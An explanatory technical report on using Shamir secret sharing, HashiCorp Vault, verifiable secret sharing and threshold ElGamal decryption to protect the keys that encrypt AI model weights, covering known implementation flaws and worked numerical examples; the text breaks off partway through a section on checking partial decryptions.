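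Programmers sometimes avoid random coefficients on purpose. Alan Reiner, the developer of the Bitcoin wallet Armory, explained in a 2014 email that Armory's coefficients were deterministic so that users could print more shares later and still use the old ones. According to Casa, a company that sells Bitcoin security products, the programmer Gregory Maxwell found that Armory used repeated hashing instead of random numbers. This and other errors broke the scheme whatever threshold the user had chosen.

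Random coefficients also allow more shares to be created. Any three shares in the example determine the polynomial, and so the share for a sixth holder, f(6) = 18. But anyone who combines three shares also learns the secret.

A weak random number generator can accidentally make the coefficients predictable. Suppose the generator has only 2³² starting states. A thief with one share can try each state, compute the coefficients it would produce, and use the share to calculate a candidate key. The thief then has at most 4.3 billion candidates to test against the encrypted weights, even if the threshold is ten.

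A recent failure affected wallet keys rather than shares. According to the hardware wallet maker Ledger (2026), its competitor Coldcard reported on 31 July 2026 that a firmware bug had weakened the keys generated by some of its devices, leading to significant losses. The CyberSec Guru's *Nearly $40 Million in Bitcoin Stolen After COLDCARD Seed Generation Flaw* traces the bug to a 2021 software change that made the devices use a software generator by mistake. The recovery phrases still looked normal, so users had no warning. These details are provisional because Coldcard's maker had not yet published a full technical analysis.

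### Leaks through timing

A mathematically correct program can still leak shares through its running time. Programs often multiply in GF(2⁸) by looking up logarithms in a table, and the entry they read depends on a secret byte. The processor keeps recently used memory in a small, fast cache. Another program on the same machine can sometimes measure which parts of the table are in the cache and learn something about the byte.

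HashiCorp's Vault, a server that stores passwords and keys, had a cache-timing weakness known as CVE-2023-25000. By default, Vault splits the key that unlocks it into Shamir shares, which it combines during an unseal operation. According to HashiCorp's *Vault Vulnerable to Cache-Timing Attacks During Seal and Unseal Operations* (2023), an attacker would need access to the host machine and would have to observe a large number of unseal operations. This could reduce the number of possible shares the attacker had to try.

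HashiCorp said it was unclear how practical the attack was. OSV's *CVE-2023-25000* (2023), a vulnerability database entry, lists a medium severity score of 5.0 out of 10, because the attack is complex and requires local access, high privileges and some action by a user. The flaw affected versions up to 1.13.0, 1.12.4 and 1.11.8. HashiCorp removed the table lookups in versions 1.13.1, 1.12.5 and 1.11.9.

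Similar flaws were reported in 2025 in a Python library for verifiable secret sharing. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-29780* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes how an attacker who could time some of the library's matrix operations might recover secret information, because Python doesn't guarantee that an operation takes the same time for every input. NVD's *CVE-2025-29779* (2025), from the US National Vulnerability Database, covers the library's weak protection against fault injection, in which an attacker disturbs the hardware to make a computation go wrong. No fixed version existed when the entry appeared, and the recommended long-term remedy was to rewrite the critical functions in a lower-level language such as Rust.

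ReleaseAlert's *CVE-2026-44368* describes a flaw in PyQuorum, another library for secret sharing. The time PyQuorum took to multiply depended on how many 1 bits a number contained. An attacker who could time enough operations, perhaps over a network, might recover the shares one by one and then the secret. Version 0.2.1 fixes the flaw.

Timing attacks usually require many measurements. A developer who combines the shares of a weight key a few times a year, on a machine that runs nothing else, gives an attacker little to measure. A service that combines them for every model load is more exposed.

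### The wrong threshold

Some software has not enforced the threshold its users asked for. RustSec's *Threshold value is ignored (all shares are n=3)* (2020) reports that the Rust library shamir always used a threshold of three. If a developer asked for 5-of-9, any three holders could recover the key, and if they asked for 2-of-3, losing one share would make the key unrecoverable. Version 2.0.0 fixed this.

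Ledger's *Extracting seeds from Wallets* (2019) describes a worse case. HTC's Exodus phone divided the owner's wallet key among five trusted contacts so that any three could restore it. Ledger's security team found that an attacker could recover the key remotely from one part. HTC fixed the bug, but Ledger's post does not explain the cause.

The threshold can also be too high. Trail of Bits later reported that, in several protocols for creating a shared key, one malicious participant could secretly raise the number of shares needed to recover it. Holders can catch this, and the error in the shamir library, by testing recovery with exactly t shares and then with t − 1 before they encrypt any weights. The t − 1 test would not have exposed a flaw like the one in the Exodus unless the testers already knew how to exploit it.

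## How does HashiCorp Vault use key shares?

HashiCorp's Vault, the server with the cache-timing weakness described above, is a widely used program that relies on Shamir's scheme. An AI developer could keep a wrapping key in it. By default, any three of five shares open a Vault server. This opens the whole store rather than a single key, and the store stays open until somebody closes it or the server stops.

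### From the shares to the stored data

Vault encrypts its data before writing it to storage, because HashiCorp treats the storage as untrusted. A server that has just started can find the encrypted data but can't read it. HashiCorp calls this state "sealed". According to HashiCorp's *Seal/Unseal*, a page of Vault's documentation, four steps lead from the shares to the data:

1. Enough shares reconstruct the unseal key.
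2. The unseal key decrypts the root key, which Vault stores in encrypted form next to the data.
3. The root key decrypts the keyring, which contains the encryption key.
4. The encryption key decrypts the data.

The documentation is inconsistent about the first step. HashiCorp's *operator init*, which describes the setup command, has the shares reconstruct the root key directly.

An attacker who steals the keyring from a running server and can read Vault's storage can decrypt copies of the root key and the unseal key without any shares. According to a comment in HashiCorp's source code, Vault stores a copy of the root key encrypted under the keyring, and since version 1.3 it has also stored a copy of the unseal key among the encrypted data. Standby servers, which take over if the main one fails, need these copies after a key change.

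### What a share looks like

Vault splits the unseal key byte by byte in GF(2⁸), with a new random polynomial for each byte. HashiCorp's published code allows between 2 and 255 shares and a threshold of at least 2. The coefficients can be zero, as perfect secrecy requires. Vault randomly assigns each holder a different point from 1 to 255. Every byte of a share uses the same point, so Vault records it once, as an extra byte at the end of the share.

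A share of a 32-byte key is therefore 33 bytes long, or 66 hexadecimal characters, at two per byte. The sample share in HashiCorp's *Using PGP, GnuPG, and keybase* ends in 01, so it belongs to the holder at point 1.

The function that combines shares rejects repeated points and shares of unequal length, but does not test for false shares. A false share produces a wrong unseal key, which fails to decrypt the root key.

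### Creating and delivering the shares

An operator sets up Vault by running one command on one server, even if several servers will share the storage. As the dealer, that server generates the keys, splits the unseal key and prints the shares. It also produces an unsplit root token, a login credential with every permission.

In early versions, the operator who ran the command received every share in readable form. HashiCorp concedes that this "defeats the promises of Vault's security model". Since version 0.3, the operator can supply a PGP public key for each holder. Vault encrypts each share with its holder's key before printing it, so the operator can send the encrypted shares over almost any channel. A separate option encrypts the root token.

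PGP encryption is optional, and an operator who leaves it out still sees all the shares. Even with encryption, the operator supplies the list of public keys and could substitute their own for a holder's, so the holders should compare the list with their real keys. An intruder who controls the server during setup can copy the unseal key before Vault encrypts anything. An encrypted share is also only computationally secure in transit.

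The holders must then store their shares securely. *Dreaming of a Better User Experience for Shamir's*, a blog post from the OpenBao project, which develops a variant of Vault, describes this as hard. The shares are long random strings in any encoding, and people struggle to store and type them.

### Unsealing after a restart

After a restart, the holders enter their shares one at a time, in any order, and can use different computers. The server counts the shares it has received and combines them once it has enough, so it sees every share entered as well as the reconstructed key.

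The holders have to enter shares into each server in a cluster separately, because a server doesn't pass the shares it receives to the others. If a power cut stops a cluster of five servers, the holders have to enter 15 shares, three for each server, to open them all.

A Vault server stays unsealed until it restarts, its storage fails beyond recovery, or somebody seals it. Sealing discards the root key from memory. An operator with root privileges who notices an intrusion can seal the server alone, although unsealing it again takes three people.

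### Replacing the shares

When a holder leaves, the others can create a new set of shares by rekeying. HashiCorp's *operator rekey* describes the procedure:

1. An operator starts the process on an unsealed server and chooses the new number of shares and the new threshold. Vault returns a one-time number that identifies this attempt.
2. Enough current holders submit their existing shares along with that number.
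3. Vault generates a new unseal key and splits it, optionally encrypting each new share with PGP.

An optional verification round tests the new shares. The store stays available throughout.

This differs from the refresh that Shamir recommended, which changes the shares but keeps the secret. Vault also changes the unseal key, so old shares can open only old backups, each of which contains the root key encrypted under the unseal key in use when it was made. If a former holder might have access to two other old shares and a backup, the developer should also replace the secrets stored in Vault. For model weights, that means wrapping the file key again under a new wrapping key and destroying every copy of the old wrapped key that the developer can reach.

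Before version 2.0.0, anyone with network access to the server could start a rekey without logging in, though completing it still required enough shares. An attacker could block the real operators by starting rekeys repeatedly, according to HashiCorp's *Vault Vulnerable to Denial-of-Service via Unauthenticated Root Token Generation/Rekey Operations* (2026). Version 2.0.0, released on 14 April 2026 according to HashiCorp's *Vault 2.x release notes* (2026), requires a login token in addition to the shares. The same change applies to creating a new root token, so under the default settings the holders can no longer create one with their shares alone.

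### Automatic unsealing

Entering shares by hand is awkward when software starts and stops servers automatically, and HashiCorp recommends automatic unsealing for most users. With automatic unsealing, a cloud provider's key service or a hardware security module replaces the unseal key. When Vault starts, it sends the encrypted root key to the service or module, which decrypts it without any share holder taking part.

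Setup still produces five shares with a threshold of three by default, but these are shares of a recovery key, which can't decrypt the root key. The holders use them to authorise certain operations, such as creating a root token.

| | Shamir shares | Automatic unsealing |
|---|---|---|
| What decrypts the root key | The unseal key, from three of five shares | The external service |
| What the holders' shares do | Open the store and authorise operations | Authorise operations |
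| What happens after a restart | Three holders enter shares on each server | The server opens by itself |
| What makes the store unrecoverable | Losing three shares before a restart | Losing the key in the external service |

The recovery shares are therefore only part of an approval workflow. Anyone with a copy of the storage and permission to use the key in the external service can decrypt the root key without the shares, so the administrators of that service now control the data instead of the five holders.

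When an operator moves an existing Vault from Shamir shares to automatic unsealing, the holders' old shares become recovery shares. At least three of the five holders must take part in the move, but the other two may not realize that their shares can no longer restore the store in an emergency. If somebody permanently deletes the key in the external service, even all five shares and a full backup cannot restore the data.

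Automatic unsealing also weakens the emergency seal. An operator can still seal a server, but the server unseals itself at the next restart, so anyone who can restart it can undo the seal without any key shares.

The paid edition of Vault can use two or three external services at once, any one of which is enough to open the store. HashiCorp advises choosing services that are unlikely to fail together, such as two cloud providers. Using several services, like keeping full copies of a key, protects against loss but makes theft easier. Vault doesn't allow Shamir shares as one of the options.

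### Sealed and running servers

The shares protect a sealed server and its backups. A thief who copies the disk gets only encrypted data, even if the thief also has two shares.

HashiCorp's *Security model* does not cover attackers who can inspect the memory of a running Vault or who have full control of its storage. An attacker who controls the storage could delete everything or restore an earlier state. Restoring a state from before a rekey could make the old shares work again.

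Vault must keep sensitive data in memory to function, so HashiCorp advises operators to disable swapping, in which the operating system moves memory to disk. This is especially important in containers, where Vault has been unable to lock its memory to prevent swapping since version 2.0.2, according to HashiCorp's release notes.

A flaw in the running server can also give an attacker access to the secrets without reading the memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported in August that the security firm Cyata had found 14 flaws in products from HashiCorp and its competitor CyberArk, nine of them in Vault. One of the nine was the first reported flaw in Vault's ten-year history that let an attacker run their own code on the server. According to Computer Weekly (2025), it had apparently been exploitable for almost that long. Together, the nine flaws affected several common login methods, including passwords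 and multi-factor authentication. Cyata attributed them to errors in the program's logic.

HashiCorp (2025) confirmed the findings, published eight bulletins on flaws it had fixed, and described one further issue as low-risk but not yet fixed. A sealed Vault doesn't accept logins, so an attacker can exploit flaws in the login process only after the key-share holders have unsealed the server, and requiring more shares to unseal it would not have prevented such an attack.

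### OpenBao

OpenBao is an open-source fork of Vault that still shares much of its design. OpenBao's *Seal/Unseal* describes the same chain of keys, the same unsealing procedure and the same limits on recovery keys. In the Hacker News thread *Cracking the Vault*, cipherboy wrote on behalf of the project that eight of the nine flaws Cyata found in Vault also affected OpenBao.

OpenBao's handling of key shares differs from Vault's mainly in key replacement, which OpenBao calls rotation. OpenBao has designed separate network addresses for rotation that require a login, and operators can switch off the older addresses that don't. Servers had not reliably enforced this setting before forwarding a request to the active server, a flaw that OpenBao (2026) fixed in version 2.6.6, released on 19 November 2026.

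One of OpenBao's design documents also proposes making recovery keys optional under automatic unsealing. Without recovery keys, there would be no holders of key shares, but this wouldn't change who can decrypt the root key.

### A wrapping key for weights in Vault

If a developer stores a wrapping key in Vault, a chain of five keys links the holders' shares to the weights: the unseal key, the root key, Vault's encryption key, the wrapping key and the file key. Only the unseal key is split into shares. Once three holders have unsealed the server, any program with the right permission can use the wrapping key any number of times.

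Suppose a company loads its model 200 times a day and restarts Vault every 90 days. The people who hold key shares then supply them once for every 18,000 loads. If Vault unseals automatically, they don't supply them even at a restart. An employee whose account has access to the wrapping key can take it without any shares, as can a thief who steals that employee's credentials or anyone with a root token.

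Vault's access policies can restrict who uses the wrapping key. If the operator has turned on audit logging, Vault records each request before it releases a secret. Both controls are useful but, like an approval workflow, they depend on the server's software.

A developer could require three holders for each use of the wrapping key by sealing Vault again afterwards. This might suit an archived copy of the weights that nobody needs for months. The key would need its own Vault, because sealing makes everything else in it unavailable, and that Vault would have to use Shamir shares instead of automatic unsealing. This would be impractical for a model that servers load all day, because the holders would have to enter their shares for every load.

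## How can holders check the dealer and one another?

Holders of Vault shares have to trust the server that dealt them, because they can't tell whether it split the key correctly. If a recovery fails, nobody can tell which share was false. Verifiable secret sharing adds checks against a dealer whose shares fit no single secret and a holder who later submits a false share.

A dishonest dealer can do lasting damage by sending a holder the wrong share. Take a 2-of-3 scheme modulo 11 with the polynomial f(z) = 7 + 3z, which gives the shares 10, 2 and 5. If the dealer sends holder 3 a 6 instead of a 5, holders 1 and 2 still recover the correct secret, 7, but holders 1 and 3 recover 1, and holders 2 and 3 recover 5.

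Chor, Goldwasser and colleagues (1985), in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Achieving Simultaneity in the Presence of Faults*, introduced verifiable secret sharing. They pointed out that when the dealer is dishonest, there may be no definite secret. Their solution was slow. It shared a single bit, every holder had to exchange messages with the dealer, and the computing time roughly doubled with each additional dishonest participant it tolerated.

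### Feldman's scheme

Feldman (1987), in *A Practical Scheme for Non-interactive Verifiable Secret Sharing*, found a much faster method in which only the dealer sends messages during the sharing. It combines Shamir's scheme with a group in which discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The group has a public element g whose powers repeat after q steps, where q is a prime. In the form that most people use today, it works like this:

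1. The dealer draws a random polynomial f(z) = s + a₁z + … + aₜ₋₁zᵗ⁻¹ modulo q, where s is the secret.
2. The dealer publishes a commitment to each coefficient, which is g raised to that coefficient. Call these C₀, C₁ and so on, so that C₀ = gˢ.
3. The dealer privately sends holder i the share f(i).
4. Holder i raises g to the power f(i) and checks that the result equals C₀ × C₁ⁱ × C₂^(i²) × …, with one factor for each commitment.

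For the polynomial 7 + 3z, the group can again be the eleven powers of 2 modulo 23, so shares are numbers modulo 11 and commitments are numbers modulo 23. The dealer publishes the commitments 2⁷ = 13 and 2³ = 8. Holder 3, whose share is 5, computes 2⁵ = 9 and compares it with 13 × 8³, which is also 9. If the dealer had sent 6 instead, holder 3 would have got 2⁶ = 18 and rejected the share.

The check works because multiplying powers of 2 adds their exponents. The product 13 × 8³ is 2⁷ × (2³)³ = 2¹⁶, and 16 is f(3) before reduction modulo 11. Holder 3 therefore evaluates the polynomial in the exponent without learning the coefficients 7 and 3. Even a dealer with unlimited computing power can't cheat, because each commitment corresponds to exactly one exponent modulo 11.

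The combiner can run the same check on every share it receives during recovery. If two holders in a 3-of-5 scheme submit false shares, it rejects them and uses the other three. Reed–Solomon decoding can't correct two false shares in this scheme.

Holders can also update the commitments when they refresh their shares. Suppose somebody deals shares of the polynomial 4z, whose value at zero is 0. Its commitments are 2⁰ = 1 and 2⁴ = 16, and everyone can see from the 1 that the refresh won't change the secret. Multiplying the old commitments by these gives the new ones, 13 and 13. Holder 3 adds 4 × 3 = 12 to the old share of 5, which gives 6 modulo 11. The new share passes the check because 2⁶ and 13 × 13³ are both 18.

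Holders must also count the commitments. A 2-of-3 scheme should have exactly two. If the dealer publishes a third, the polynomial can have a z² term, and every share may pass its check even though two holders can no longer recover the secret. In the protocols that Trail of Bits examined, one participant could raise the threshold because the others did not check this count.

### What the commitments reveal

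Feldman's commitments include C₀ = gˢ. If s is the private half of a randomly generated key pair, this reveals nothing new, because gˢ is the public key. The risk is greater for other secrets, such as one derived from a weak password. An attacker who suspects this can raise g to each guess and compare the result with C₀, without any shares or a copy of the weights.

Feldman knew about this problem, so his original scheme hides the secret in a few bits of a random exponent instead of using the secret as the exponent. Guessing those bits is provably as hard as finding the whole discrete logarithm. Each sharing hides only a few bits, so a long key needs many sharings. *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Stadler, 1996) describes the simpler form used above, for cases where gˢ is already public.

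A random symmetric key is safe from guessing in the simpler form, but publishing gˢ weakens it. In a group of about 2²⁵⁶ elements, the best known general methods for finding discrete logarithms can recover the key from gˢ in roughly 2¹²⁸ steps, whereas guessing it could take up to 2²⁵⁶ tries. Neither is feasible on ordinary computers, but a large quantum computer could recover the key from gˢ.

*Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Pedersen, 1992) removed this leak by adding a second random number to each commitment. The scheme uses two public group elements, g and h, chosen so that nobody knows which power of g equals h. To commit to a number s, the dealer draws a random number r and publishes gˢ × hʳ.

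The dealer now needs two polynomials, one for the secret and one for the random numbers. Suppose g = 2, h = 3, the secret polynomial is still 7 + 3z, and the dealer draws 4 + 5z as the second. Commitments are computed modulo 23 and shares modulo 11. The commitments are 2⁷ × 3⁴ = 18 and 2³ × 3⁵ = 12. Holder 3 receives 5 from the first polynomial and 8 from the second, then checks that 2⁵ × 3⁸ equals 18 × 12³. Both are 8.

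The commitment 18 reveals nothing about the secret, because each of the 11 possible secrets has exactly one random number that gives 18. For example, 2⁷ × 3⁴ and 2¹ × 3² both equal 18. Pedersen proved that seeing the commitments and any t − 1 shares leaves every secret as likely as before.

But a dealer who knew both of those ways of writing 18 could claim either 7 or 1 as the secret. Anyone who knows both can also compute the power of g that equals h. Here the exponent is (7 − 1)/(2 − 4) = −3, or 8 modulo 11, and 2⁸ = 3 modulo 23. Deceiving the holders this way is therefore at least as hard as finding a discrete logarithm, which is easy modulo 23 but infeasible in a large enough group. The dealer must not choose h alone, because a dealer who computes h as a power of g already knows the exponent. Pedersen suggested that a trusted centre or the participants together should choose h.

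No scheme in which only the dealer sends messages can unconditionally guarantee both that the secret stays hidden and that the shares are consistent. To show this, Pedersen considers t − 1 holders with unlimited computing power. They can try every possible share for one more holder and keep any that passes the public check. If even a dealer with unlimited computing power can't create inconsistent shares, every share that passes must yield the true secret, so these holders can recover it.

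Pedersen's scheme is usually better for a long-lived secret. An attacker can save Feldman's commitments and keep trying to extract the key from them for as long as the weights remain valuable. To cheat under Pedersen's scheme, a dealer has to break the commitments before finishing the distribution, though a holder who broke them later could still submit a false share during recovery. Pedersen's scheme also requires each holder to store two numbers instead of one, or 64 bytes for a 256-bit key.

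Feldman's scheme is enough for a private key. Pedersen explains in *Distributed Provers and Verifiable Secret Sharing Based on the Discrete Logarithm Problem* that the public key already determines the private key, so sharing it doesn't require perfect secrecy. Pedersen's scheme makes more sense for a symmetric wrapping key.

### Complaints and broadcast

If a holder reports that a share failed the check, the others don't know whether the dealer sent a bad share or the holder is lying to discredit the dealer.

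In a complaint round, a holder who disputes their share announces a complaint, and the dealer has to publish the share so that everyone can check it against the commitments. The holder keeps the share if it passes, but the holders reject the dealer if it fails or the dealer doesn't answer. Once t holders have complained, the holders should reject the dealer without asking for the shares, because anyone could reconstruct the secret from t published shares. This rejection is justified if at most t − 1 holders are dishonest, since at least one of the complaints must then be genuine.

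Pedersen describes a variant in which the dealer signs every share. A holder who receives a bad share can publish it with its signature, which proves the dealer's fault without requiring the dealer to respond. This doesn't help a holder who received no share.

An accident can also expose an honest holder's share. If a message is lost and the dealer responds by publishing the share, an attacker needs one fewer share to recover the key. A developer dealing a weight key to five people would do better to discard all the shares and start again with a new polynomial.

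All these checks assume a broadcast channel, on which everyone receives the same message and knows that the others received it too. *Broadcast and Verifiable Secret Sharing* (Kumaresan, 2012) treats broadcast and verifiable sharing as building blocks of the same larger protocols. Without broadcast, a dealer can give different commitments to different holders. In the Feldman example, the dealer could send the commitments (13, 8) to holders 1 and 2, but send (13, 13) to holder 3 with a share of 6. Everyone's check passes, but holders 1 and 3 will recover the secret as 1 instead of 7.

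A few people can prevent this by reading out a hash of the commitments on a call. Servers need a protocol for agreeing on what the dealer sent. Feldman sketched one that works when fewer than a third of the participants are dishonest. He also sketched a more complicated one that works when fewer than half are dishonest, but it requires digital signatures.

### How many holders can be dishonest

The number of dishonest holders a scheme can tolerate depends on how strong the guarantee must be. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson showed that perfect security, with no chance of error and no assumptions about computing power, is possible if fewer than a third are dishonest. A scheme therefore needs at least seven holders to tolerate two dishonest ones. A broadcast channel doesn't raise the one-third limit.

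Rabin and Ben-Or, in *Verifiable Secret Sharing and Multiparty Protocols with Honest Majority* (1989), raised the limit to just under half. Their scheme requires a broadcast channel and has a tiny chance of error, but its security still doesn't depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

Simple arithmetic can replace signatures. Suppose holder 3 has the share 5 and may later have to prove it to holder 1. The dealer gives holder 3 an extra random number, 4, and gives holder 1 the numbers 6 and 7, chosen so that 5 + 6 × 4 = 7 modulo 11. Holder 1 learns nothing about the share, because every possible share fits some extra number. To pass off 6 as the share, holder 3 would have to change the extra number from 4 to 2, but can't work that out without knowing the first of holder 1's numbers. A guess succeeds one time in ten, or almost never if a large prime replaces 11.

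A dishonest dealer could hand out numbers that don't match. Rabin and Ben-Or therefore have the dealer issue many sets of numbers for each pair of holders. The holder of the share asks to see a random half of the sets, and if those are all correct, at least one of the rest almost certainly is too.

Feldman's and Pedersen's schemes also suit an honest majority, though they rely on discrete logarithms. If two of five holders are dishonest, the other three can still recover a 3-of-5 key. A 4-of-5 key is harder to steal, but the same two holders could make it unrecoverable by refusing to cooperate.

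According to *Feldman's Verifiable Secret Sharing for a Dishonest Majority*, most research assumes an honest majority mainly so that a corrupt recipient can't stop an honest dealer from sharing a secret. The paper proves a variant of Feldman's scheme secure without that assumption. For a weight key, the risk of an interrupted setup seems acceptable because the dealer still has the key and can start again, ideally after replacing whoever interfered.

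### Letting outsiders check

The schemes above let holders check only their own shares. Stadler pointed out that holders don't know whether the people they would need for a recovery have valid ones. In publicly verifiable secret sharing, the dealer encrypts each share with its holder's public key and publishes the encrypted shares with a proof that anyone can check. An auditor could then confirm that five companies hold consistent shares of a wrapping key without being able to decrypt any of the shares.

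Stadler's proof for secrets in the exponent relies on unusual mathematics and needs many rounds to make cheating unlikely. *A Simple Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing Scheme* (Schoenmakers, 1999) gives a faster version that works in any group where discrete logarithms are hard to compute. It uses two group elements, g and G, chosen so that nobody knows the discrete logarithm of one with respect to the other.

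Take g = 2 and G = 3, and the same polynomial, 7 + 3z. Holder 3 has the private key 4 and the public key 3⁴ = 12. The dealer publishes Feldman's commitments, 13 and 8, and encrypts the share by raising holder 3's public key to the power of the share: 12⁵ = 18. Anyone can calculate 2⁵ = 9 from the commitments, as holder 3 did before. The dealer then has to prove that the exponent that turns 2 into 9 also turns 12 into 18, without revealing that it is 5. The proof, which Chaum and Pedersen devised, has four steps:

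1. The dealer draws a random number, say 6, and announces 2⁶ = 18 and 12⁶ = 9.
2. The verifier picks a random challenge, say 4.
3. The dealer answers with 6 − 5 × 4, which is 8 modulo 11.
4. The verifier checks that 2⁸ × 9⁴ = 18 and 12⁸ × 18⁴ = 9.

The random 6 masks the share in the answer. If the two exponents differed, the dealer could answer at most one of the 11 possible challenges. In practice, the dealer computes the challenge by hashing the public values, so no verifier has to be present and anyone can check the proof later. Threshold decryption uses similar proofs to show that holders have computed their parts correctly.

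Holder 3 decrypts 18 by raising it to the power 3, the inverse of the private key, 4, modulo 11. The result is 13, or 3⁵. Holder 2 similarly gets 9, or 3². The Lagrange coefficients are 3 for holder 2 and −2 for holder 3, so the combiner calculates 9³ × 13⁻² = 2, which is 3⁷. Each holder must also prove that its decrypted value is correct.

The holders recover G raised to the power 7, not 7 itself. A developer can hash that value into a symmetric wrapping key, but holders can't use the scheme to directly recover an existing private key that is an exponent. Camenisch and Shoup (2003) designed an encryption system that lets holders recover the exponent, with an efficient proof that a ciphertext contains the discrete logarithm of a public value. They listed key escrow and publicly verifiable sharing among its uses.

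Public checking eliminates the complaint round, because everyone can check whether an encrypted share is valid. But attackers can download all the encrypted shares. They then need only t of the holders' private keys, or a way to break the encryption, so the secrecy is computational.

### Hash-based checks and PiVer

Feldman's and Pedersen's schemes need commitments that can be multiplied together. In *PiVer*, Atapoor, Baghery and colleagues (2026) propose a family of schemes that works with any secure commitment, including one made from a hash function. They submitted it to NIST's call for threshold schemes as a "gadget", a component for other protocols. The write-up is a preview, so the design may still change.

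In the hash-based version, each holder checks a random combination of two polynomials. Suppose, working modulo 11, the dealer shares 7 + 3z and also draws a second random polynomial, 2 + 9z. Holder 3 gets their values at z = 3, which are 5 and 7. The dealer publishes a hash-based commitment to each holder's pair of values and hashes all the commitments to get a challenge, say 4. The dealer then publishes the second polynomial plus four times the first, which is 8 + 10z. Holder 3 checks that 7 + 4 × 5 and 8 + 10 × 3 both equal 5, and that the commitment matches the pair. The second polynomial masks the first in the published combination. If the honest holders' shares didn't fit one polynomial of the right degree, then for a random challenge their combined values would almost never fit one either.

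The security of the values published in the hash-based version doesn't depend on discrete logarithms being hard to compute, so this version can withstand quantum attacks. But hash commitments can't be multiplied together as Feldman's can, so holders have no equally simple way to update them when they refresh their shares.

With the hash-based version, a dealer using a laptop took 0.83 milliseconds to split a secret among 256 parties, any 128 of whom could recover it. Shamir's scheme without checks took 0.34 milliseconds, and PiVer's alternatives to Feldman's and Pedersen's schemes took 2.2 and 2.9 milliseconds. Each party's check took less than a millisecond. These times exclude network delays, but computation is clearly no obstacle for five holders. The basic protocol needs one round of messages if everyone is honest and up to three if not, and another version never needs more than two.

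Public verification is also possible without discrete logarithms. In *Publicly Verifiable Secret Sharing*, Minh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) base their scheme on lattices. They claim it is the first post-quantum publicly verifiable scheme with a security proof that doesn't treat a hash function as perfectly random.

### Does the shared key open the weights?

Verification proves only that the shares are consistent. A dealer could share a random number, keep the real wrapping key, and still pass every check.

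If the wrapping key is a key pair and the dealer used Feldman's scheme, the holders can rule this out by comparing C₀ with the public key that wrapped the file key. In the example, both must be 13. A match doesn't show that the developer wrapped the right file key, so somebody has to decrypt the file to check.

For that test, t holders can recover the wrapping key on an isolated machine, unwrap the file key, decrypt the weights and compare their hash with that of the original model. If each tensor has its own key, as in the CryptoTensors format, they need to test every key. With verifiable sharing, a successful test also shows that any other group of t valid shares will recover the right key. With plain Shamir sharing, a successful test by holders 1, 2 and 3 doesn't check the shares of holders 4 and 5. The test exposes the key and the weights to the machine, so the holders should wipe it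 afterwards.

No test can show that the dealer deleted the key, because keeping a copy changes neither the shares nor the commitments. Holders can watch the dealer's machine during the setup and destroy its storage afterwards, but they still have to trust that nobody copied the key before then. Alternatively, several parties can act as dealers at once, so no single machine ever has the whole key.

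## How can holders decrypt without assembling the private key?

Every recovery described so far ends with the whole key on one machine, where somebody can copy it. Desmedt and Frankel (1990), in *Threshold cryptosystems*, considered this especially bad for a private key, because the matching public key is hard to replace once other people use it. They proposed threshold decryption instead, in which each holder applies its share to the ciphertext and sends the combiner only the result.

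### One public key and several partial decryptions

Threshold decryption works in four steps:

1. A dealer creates a key pair, publishes the public key and gives each holder a share of the private key. The dealer also publishes a verification key for each holder, which lets others check that holder's work.
2. Anyone can encrypt with the public key, exactly as if one person held the private key.
3. To decrypt, a client sends the ciphertext to the holders. Each holder that agrees to the request returns a partial decryption.
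4. The combiner, which can be the client itself, checks the partial decryptions and turns any t valid ones into the plaintext.

The holders need to decrypt only the 32-byte file key, not the weights. *A New and Improved Paradigm for Hybrid Encryption Secure Against Chosen-Ciphertext Attack* (Desmedt, Gennaro and colleagues, 2009) describes the general form of hybrid encryption, in which a public-key step encrypts a random key and a symmetric cipher encrypts the data with that key. Here the random key is the file key, and the machine that encrypts it doesn't have to know who the holders are or how many of them must agree.

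A partial decryption is useful for only one ciphertext, so a combiner that keeps everything it receives can reopen the same file but not the next one. In Vault, by contrast, three holders open the whole store, which then stays open.

### Threshold ElGamal

Desmedt and Frankel built their system on ElGamal encryption, which uses a group where discrete logarithms are hard to compute. The private key is an exponent x, and the public key is h = gˣ. To encrypt a message M, the sender draws a random exponent r and sends two values, u = gʳ and c = M × hʳ. The factor hʳ is a mask that hides the message. The owner of the private key can compute the mask as uˣ, since uˣ and hʳ both equal g raised to r × x, and then divide c by it to recover M.

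The mask is uˣ, where x is the private key, so the combiner can interpolate in the exponent, as in Schoenmakers's scheme. Holder i, with share xᵢ, returns u to the power xᵢ. The combiner raises each of these values to the holder's Lagrange coefficient and multiplies the results, which gives uˣ without anyone computing x.

The 2-of-3 example from the previous section shows this with small numbers. The group is the powers of 2 modulo 23, the private key is 7, and the polynomial 7 + 3z gives the shares 10, 2 and 5. The public key is 2⁷ = 13. To encrypt the message 3 with r = 4, the sender computes u = 2⁴ = 16 and the mask 13⁴ = 18, then multiplies 3 by 18 to get 8. The ciphertext is (16, 8).

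Holder 1 returns 16¹⁰ = 13 and holder 2 returns 16² = 3. Their Lagrange coefficients are 2 and −1, so the combiner computes 13² × 3⁻¹ = 18, which is the mask. Dividing 8 by 18 modulo 23 gives 3, the message. Holders 1 and 3 can recover the same mask. Holder 3 returns 16⁵ = 6, and the coefficients are 7 and 5 modulo 11, so the combiner computes 13⁷ × 6⁵ = 18.

The combiner now has 13, 3 and 18. To get holder 1's share, it would have to find the exponent that turns 16 into 13, which is a discrete logarithm. The mask can't decrypt another ciphertext, because a new r produces a new mask.

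In practice, the file key is a string of bits rather than an element of the group, so the sender hashes the mask and XORs the hash with the file key. This doesn't change what the holders do.

The exponents must be numbers modulo a prime, or the combiner can't always compute the Lagrange coefficients. The number 5 has 22 different powers modulo 23, so its exponents are numbers modulo 22. To combine the shares of holders 1 and 3, the combiner would have to divide by 2, which has no inverse modulo 22. Desmedt and Frankel first avoided this problem with special finite fields, and René Peralta suggested to them the simpler remedy of using g² instead of g. Here 5² = 2 modulo 23, and the eleven powers of 2 form the group in the example.

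In the same paper, Desmedt and Frankel wrote that once every holder has a share, the dealer "can blow itself up". Any t holders can still pool their shares, compute the private key and go on using it in secret. To stop holders from finding one another, Desmedt and Frankel proposed giving them pseudonyms and untraceable channels. That seems hard to arrange inside one company, where five colleagues who look after a weight key will soon know who the others are. Choosing holders who work for different organisations is a more practical way to make collusion harder.

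### Proving that a partial decryption is correct

A holder can spoil the result by returning a wrong value. If holder 2 returns 6 instead of 3, the combiner computes the mask as 13² × 6⁻¹ = 9 and the message as 6.

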